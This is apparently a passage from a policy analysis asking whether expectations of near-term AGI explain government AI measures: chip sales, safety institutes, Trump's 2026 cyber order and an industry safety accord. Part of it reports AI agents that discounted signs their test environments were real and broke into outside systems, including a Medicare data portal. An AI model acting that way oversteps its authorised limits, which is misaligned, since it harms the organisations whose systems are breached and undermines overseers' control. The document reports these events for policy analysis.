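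The sequence of events suggests that trade and lobbying explain the decision to allow H20 sales better than beliefs about AGI timelines do. The same administration restricted the chip in April and allowed its sale again in July, a month before GPT-5 came out, and nothing suggests that its officials had become more sceptical about AGI in between. Nine days after Nvidia's announcement, the White House's Action Plan described denying adversaries advanced computing as a matter of national security and proposed new controls on parts for chipmaking equipment. Scepticism about AGI is a more plausible explanation for allowing H200 sales, because Sacks and Krishnan had stated it publicly by then and the chip was powerful enough for training frontier models. Even so, their scepticism may mainly have removed an objection to a sale that Nvidia and Trump wanted anyway. *Yes AI Continues to Make Rapid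 Progress* accuses Sacks of repeating Nvidia's arguments almost word for word, and if that is fair, his doubts about AGI and his support for the sales may have had the same source.

### Britain after the change of government

The Labour Party won Britain's general election in July 2024 and inherited the AI Safety Institute, a showpiece of the previous Conservative government. The new government was short of money. In August it kept the institute but shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects, including an £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh. It said the Conservatives had never funded these projects.

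Technology secretary Peter Kyle renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, three days after Vance's speech in Paris. He said it would concentrate on serious dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office. The name and its timing suggest ministers wanted to please the US government, but the institute's work on loss of control over AI grew. In July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

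The budget has also stayed substantial since the taskforce's initial £100 million. The Associated Press put the American centre's $10 million at about an eighth of its British counterpart's annual budget in 2026, which implies a British budget of roughly £60 million a year.

Britain's change of government is a limited test of whether these policies depended on belief in near-term AGI, because the new ministers may have had similar expectations. Labour had wanted stricter rules for advanced AI than Sunak did, and its ministers also took the possibility of AGI seriously. The institute's survival does show that it did not depend on Sunak, Clifford or Hogarth personally. Keeping it was also easier for Labour than passing the binding rules it had promised for the most powerful models, for which it had introduced no bill by the end of 2025.

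### Institutes in five other countries

| Country | Founded or announced | Home | Nearest international meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | February 2024 | Government agency for promoting information technology | Bletchley, November 2023 |
| Singapore | May 2024 | Nanyang Technological University | Seoul summit, May 2024 |
| Canada | 12 November 2024 | Federal innovation department | Network of institutes, San Francisco, 20–21 November 2024 |
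| South Korea | 27 November 2024 | State electronics research institute | The same meeting in San Francisco |
| India | 30 January 2025 | Universities and other partners of the IndiaAI Mission | Paris summit, 10–11 February 2025 |

None of these governments appears to have given near-term AGI as its reason. The timing suggests they had diplomatic motives. Japan's prime minister announced an institute the month after the Bletchley summit, and the other four governments acted within a few weeks of a meeting where having an institute would be useful. At the launch of South Korea's institute, the science minister said that other leading countries had founded institutes since Bletchley. The institute's first director stressed that it would help Korean companies and would not regulate them.

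Singapore's AI safety institute depended least on a forecast of near-term AGI. The government gave that title to its Digital Trust Centre, which it had opened with S$50 million in 2022, before ChatGPT, to develop tools for privacy and trustworthy data. India's minister announced an institute together with a plan to build an Indian language model, and the related research projects dealt with bias, deepfakes and privacy, which were concerns that existing AI already raised.

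Canada and South Korea come closer to the British pattern. Yoshua Bengio had been warning the Canadian government about loss of control, and the Canadian institute later joined the British alignment fund. South Korea's ministry listed loss of control among the risks its institute would study. But Canada gave its institute C$50 million over five years, about 2% of a C$2.4 billion package that went mostly to computing power. An official who thought AGI very unlikely could have approved that sum to keep Canada included in its allies' work.

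Copying makes the number of institutes misleading as evidence of what officials believed. Seven institutes could mean that seven governments separately concluded that AI was about to become dangerous, or that two did and five followed them. In the second case, the belief of a few people in London and Washington may still have been decisive for all seven, even if most of the founders didn't share it.

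### Starting a measure and keeping it

Officials may need to believe in near-term AGI to found an institution, but not to keep it a year later. Suppose a testing body costs 4 to set up and 6 to run, with an everyday benefit of 4 and an extra benefit of 40 if AGI comes soon. Founding it is worthwhile only if the probability of AGI coming soon is above 0.15. Once it exists, the setup cost is already spent, so keeping it is worthwhile if that probability is above 0.05. If companies and other agencies come to rely on its tests and the everyday benefit rises to 7, even a complete sceptic should keep it. The survival of the American and British institutes is therefore good evidence about what sustains them, but poor evidence about why Biden and Sunak founded them.

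The American centre gained supporters of this kind. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte to establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A statute would make it harder for the next president to abolish the centre, whatever that president thinks about AGI.

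By contrast, the reporting duty and the chip quotas had powerful opponents and almost no defenders in business. The measures that survived in 2025 were mostly ones the industry liked: voluntary testing, a single government contact, faster permits and help with exports. Industry preferences explain more of these decisions than a change in AGI timelines does, since they also account for the H20 chip, whose sale to China the administration restricted and then allowed without any known change of mind about AGI. They do not explain why Trump refused to let Nvidia sell Blackwell chips to China, which the company also wanted, for reasons that Biden's officials would have recognised.

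## The American orders and accord of 2026 that followed demonstrated capabilities

In 2025 the Trump administration mostly kept the AI measures that companies liked, and two of its AI advisers dismissed the idea that AGI was near. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that set up early government access to some models, and in September six companies promised him internal controls and outside audits. AI models had done something alarming shortly before both the order and the promises. The forecasts the administration had already heard were therefore probably not enough to make it act, since a government that acts on a forecast doesn't need to wait for a demonstration.

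The timing can't show how a demonstration affected officials' thinking. An official who learns that a model can break into banks may only want to protect banks from that model. Another may conclude that AI is improving faster than she thought and act on her new forecast. Both would act in the same week and might support the same order.

### What Mythos could do

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, on 7 April 2026. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) called it "strikingly capable" at computer security and found that it could discover and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user asked it to.

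The testers put a program and its source code in a container with no internet connection, and used a prompt of about a paragraph to ask Mythos to find a security flaw. The model read the code, ran the program to check its guesses, and wrote a report with a demonstration of the attack. Another copy of the model then filtered out trivial reports.

One flaw had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When computers exchange data over the internet, the receiver confirms which numbered pieces have arrived, and the sender keeps a list of the gaps. OpenBSD checked that the end of a confirmed range was valid but did not check the start. The numbers restart from zero after about four billion, so an attacker could choose a start so far away that two contradictory comparisons were both true. The program then deleted the only entry in its list, tried to attach a new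 entry to the deleted one, and crashed. A thousand runs of Mythos on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced this finding and several dozen others.

Mythos was a sudden improvement over earlier models. Anthropic's next-best model, Opus 4.6, turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos did so 181 times in a repeat of the experiment. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos one evening to find a way to take control of a remote computer, and by the next morning it had produced a complete, working attack.

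Anthropic had not specifically trained Mythos to do this. Carlini and colleagues attribute the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Officials who accepted that explanation had reason to expect other companies' models to acquire the same skill, and perhaps to expect other dangerous skills to appear just as suddenly.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in making its model look powerful, but outsiders could check much of what it reported. It published details of flaws that developers had already fixed, and cryptographic fingerprints for some others so that it could later prove what it had found. Security contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports and gave the flaw the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases. Nobody can check a forecast of AGI this way, which may be one reason Mythos persuaded people whom the forecasts had not.

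### Why Anthropic restricted the model

More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched in April, so a general release would have given attackers a tool for exploiting them. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic worried most about Mythos's ability to combine several flaws into a complete attack. The company gave Mythos to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model.

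The plan depended on a short-term forecast. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it would "not be long" before such capabilities spread, and the leading models were likely to advance substantially within months. By October the company was offering newer models, including Mythos 5.1, to security professionals who qualified for access.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called Wall Street chief executives to an urgent meeting about Mythos, according to the Associated Press story in Newsday (2026). The administration took Anthropic's warning seriously even though the two were in a legal fight over a Pentagon contract, which gave it a reason to be suspicious of the company.

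Kahn (2026) reported in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that the White House also stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos, which he called an ad hoc licensing process for a single model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable in tests by OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute, but the White House did not examine its wider release as closely. Officials with a settled view of where AI was heading would probably have treated the two models alike, so the difference suggests that the White House was responding to one famous case.

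### The 90-day draft and the cancelled signing

Officials from several agencies spent weeks negotiating an order. They disagreed about who should test models. The Commerce Department defended its testing centre's role, but the intelligence agencies wanted that role for themselves. Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, suggested a licensing system like the one for new drugs. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, publicly rebuked him.

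The draft order was milder than Hassett's idea. *Trump's unsigned AI executive order* (Cai, 2026) describes a voluntary system in which developers could submit advanced models for federal review up to 90 days before release. The system was meant to prevent devastating cyberattacks and other harm if such models fell into the wrong hands. Anthropic and OpenAI indicated that they supported the voluntary review.

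Trump cancelled the signing on 21 May, when some of the executives he had invited were already on their way to Washington. David Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had all spoken to him since the previous night. Sacks reportedly feared that voluntary review would become a licence in practice and that a later administration would make it compulsory. Trump told reporters that America was leading China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead".

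A source quoted in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) called the order "just something doomers wanted". This connects the order to people who fear superintelligent AI, but the draft was about hackers. The source was also describing objections to the order, and opponents had an interest in making it look eccentric.

Sacks, the administration's leading sceptic of AI oversight, stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in late March, about two weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos. This complicates the use of Mythos as a natural experiment, because his departure might partly explain why the administration became more willing to oversee AI. It can't explain much of the change, though, since he remained influential enough to help stop the signing.

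### The order of 2 June

Trump approved a revised order eleven days after the cancellation and signed it the next day, 2 June, without a ceremony. Mythos was no more capable than it had been on 21 May, so a new demonstration by that model can't explain why he changed his mind. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* credits Wiles, Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, with reviving the proposal. Executives at several of the largest AI companies had told officials that their models were only becoming more powerful, so the White House couldn't put off an order forever. Trump agreed once he felt enough of the industry would accept a 30-day review.

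The order, numbered 14409, has four main parts:

- Agencies had 30 days to start strengthening the cyber defences of military, intelligence and civilian networks.
- The Treasury had 30 days to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. It would coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them, and decide which patches to distribute first.
- Officials had 60 days to develop classified tests of models' cyber skills and a voluntary system of early access.
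- The attorney general was to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, including with AI agents.

Most news reports said the government could get early access to a model up to 30 days before its public release. The text that the White House published instead says up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", which might include hospitals, banks or utilities that need time to fix their systems. If a company also gave those partners a month, the government could have the model about two months before the public.

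Trump also declared that nothing in this part of the order authorised compulsory licensing, though Congress could still pass a licensing law. Sacks and Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, had asked for this language, according to Axios, and Sacks had also resisted calls to make the testing mandatory.

The shorter review lowered C in the decision rule, so officials needed less belief in future danger to support the signed order than to support the draft. If a developer is three months ahead of its closest rival, a 90-day delay could use up the whole lead, while a 30-day delay would use up about a third of it.

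Trump did not mention AGI or say when more powerful systems would arrive. He justified the order by writing that advanced capabilities "introduce new national security considerations", and promised to keep working with industry as those capabilities evolved. The White House said it was not overseeing all new models, which it called government overreach. The administration had repealed Biden's reporting duty on its first day, but it now wanted its intelligence agencies to examine models before release. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, said the administration had "belatedly discovered" the need to rebuild what it had dismantled.

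### AI agents in real systems

After Mythos raised the question of what attackers might do with a model, AI companies disclosed cases over the summer in which their own models had broken into other organisations' systems without anyone intending it. Anthropic reported four cases. In September it explained that the models had been taking part in cybersecurity tests and had been told their surroundings were simulated, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done.

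Meta and OpenAI disclosed similar incidents during tests. In a separate case, an OpenAI agent entered an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the government did not learn of it until September. On 29 September, as Basu notes, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

These incidents gave officials a more direct reason to worry about loss of control than earlier governments had. When Britain planned tests for loss of control in 2023, the available agents could barely complete ordinary tasks. By September 2026, even an official who thought AGI was decades away could want companies to keep their agents out of hospitals' computers.

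### The accord and its deadlines

Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on the day of the Times report. The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. They agreed to four layers of controls, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out in detail. On 3 December, after a meeting with officials, the White House announced dates for each:

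| Promise in September | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks whether the controls work | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
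| An independent committee of the board that oversees the work | Aim to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

The controls cover cyber, biological and chemical threats. Companies also promised to ensure that their models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. Mascellino connects this promise to the disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. The accord is broader than the June order, which covered only cyber skills. Its reference to alignment concerns what models do on their own as well as what people do with them.

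Nothing in the accord is enforceable for now, though the signatories wrote that it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into law. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

The December dates also require less than they appear to. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that a company can meet the most prominent one by hiring an auditor, because nobody has set a date for finishing an audit. Someone who expected a decisive model in 2027 would presumably care more about when the auditor reported than when it was hired.

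At the same meeting, officials and companies discussed another demonstrated capability, AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography. They repeated the government's assessment that these discoveries did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That assessment concerns only existing discoveries, not how soon AI might make more dangerous ones.

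### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new AI task force, which he named the Super Intelligence Force. Its other members include Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, the Pentagon's technology chief Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and Wiles, according to *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Associated Press, 2026). Vice President JD Vance and Bessent are also members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026).

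Trump's choice of Clayton, the head of the intelligence agencies, to lead the Force could suggest that he saw AI as a growing security threat, though he also gave Clayton responsibility for broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy and chose members with little connection to intelligence. Trump said the Force would keep America ahead and protect the interests of all Americans. AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the Force had 120 days to describe AI's risks and opportunities. The Force formally adopted its charter in mid-October. A few days later, *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) reported that it was focusing on how to use existing law to make AI companies behave responsibly.

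None of this requires a belief in near-term AGI. The name is not evidence of such a belief either, because five days earlier Trump had ordered agencies to use the term "Super Intelligence" for all AI.

### How soon officials expected more powerful systems

When Trump announced the Force, he again compared AI with the Industrial Revolution and again gave no date.

Mythos seemed to partly confirm Vance's May 2025 fear of a world without cybersecurity, so he could have supported the June order while still expecting the economy to change slowly. Opponents of the draft reportedly tried to persuade his staff to raise concerns with Trump, so they evidently thought his office might be receptive.

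Bessent wanted to explore a similar framework with China, according to a person who spoke to WIRED, and had been waiting for the administration to settle its policy at home. His plans also imply a forecast, since such talks make most sense if Chinese developers will soon have comparable models. Someone could expect this and still think American models will improve only slowly.

The companies made the most definite predictions. Anthropic expected substantial advances within months, and the executives who lobbied for the order said much the same. They expected stronger models, but their forecasts did not commit the officials who listened to any date for AGI.

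### Was the demonstrated danger enough?

The June order's network defences, clearinghouse and prosecutions would be almost as useful even if no model ever became better than Mythos, because Mythos had already found thousands of flaws that needed patching.

Early access would lose more of its value, but perhaps not all of it. Suppose the system costs 10 a year to run, and reviewing each new model as skilled as Mythos prevents damage worth 3. The system isn't worth having if two such models appear each year, because the benefit is only 6, but it is worth having if four appear, because the benefit is 12. In May, GPT-5.5 was already close to matching Mythos. On these figures, an official who expected several other developers to match Mythos within a year would support the system, even if he thought nobody would ever surpass Mythos.

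Trump's order covered only cyber skills, and this narrow scope also supports this explanation. An official who had just concluded that AGI was near would have had good reason to demand tests for autonomous behaviour and for AI that builds better AI, as Biden had done in 2024.

Officials' forecasts probably did change somewhat. Defense One reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, released soon after Mythos, had increased concern in Washington about how quickly such systems were advancing. The executives' argument about increasingly powerful models also seems to have helped revive the order after Trump cancelled it. Officials created a lasting process for testing models, which would have been an odd response to a single dangerous model. These facts suggest that they expected more models like Mythos soon.

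It is a much larger step to conclude that officials now expected AGI within five years. The administration shortened the review, disclaimed licensing and left its main civilian testing centre without a permanent leader in November. Those choices would be strange if officials expected AGI soon and feared losing control of it, but less strange if they expected it soon and mainly feared that China would build it first. Trump's explanation for cancelling the first signing is consistent with either that belief or an ordinary wish to protect American companies.

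### Voters and the midterm elections

Public opinion gave Trump another reason to act. In the week of the cancelled signing, more than 60 of his prominent supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, signed an open letter urging him to test and approve powerful models before release. A Future of Life Institute poll published on 22 May found that 79% of Republican voters wanted government testing before release, and that 87% wanted the government to have the power to block models that threaten national security. The institute campaigns for such rules, so the exact figures warrant some caution.

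The way Trump handled the June order suggests that he did not sign it mainly to please these voters. He signed it without an audience, denied that it amounted to general oversight, and did not create the power to block a model, though many of them wanted that power. Public concern probably made it harder to abandon the order, but fear of cyberattacks better explains why the Treasury and the security agencies were involved.

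Politics explains the accord better. Trump signed it in front of reporters five weeks before the midterms, with the industry's best-known executives around the table, and its mild terms let him respond to a series of frightening incidents without passing a law. The incidents still mattered, because without them the public would have been less alarmed and the companies would have had no obvious reason to promise that their models would not hack. The midterms explain the December deadlines less well, because those fell after the vote. But Democrats had won both chambers of Congress and were preparing stricter legislation, which gave the White House and the companies a reason to show that voluntary promises could work.

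### Records that could separate the explanations

The draft Politico published in May shows what officials had agreed by then, but not how they reached that agreement. Earlier drafts would be more useful, especially any written before 7 April. If officials were already preparing a testing order in March, Mythos may have sped up a decision they would have made anyway. Margin comments could also show whether someone removed a passage about later, more general systems because it might annoy Sacks or Trump.

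Briefings and intelligence assessments from April to June would be the best evidence of changed forecasts. They could show whether analysts had come to think AI could automate research or escape human control sooner, and whether Wiles, Bessent or Trump saw those estimates before deciding. If the papers discussed only unpatched software and the number of companies likely to match Mythos, the demonstrated danger was probably enough to prompt the decision. Polling memos in the same files, or messages about how the order would look before November, would strengthen the case that the motive was political.

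Some of these records may stay secret for a long time. The tests under the June order are classified, and the framework for early access was still confidential in September. That month, 28 organisations, ranging from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, signed Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which asked Trump to publish it. The framework could show whether officials planned for later models with very different skills or only for better hacking tools.

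The Super Intelligence Force's report may appear sooner. It is due around the beginning of February 2027 if the 120 days began with Trump's announcement. If the report gives dates for expected capabilities, it would be better evidence of officials' forecasts than anything Trump has said, though it would show what they believed that winter, not necessarily what they had believed in June.

Memoirs by Wiles, Bessent or Cairncross could explain what persuaded Trump between 21 May and 2 June, since all three worked on the order. But if AI continues to improve quickly, each will be tempted to remember having foreseen it. Notes from the 1 June meeting would be more trustworthy than the memoirs.
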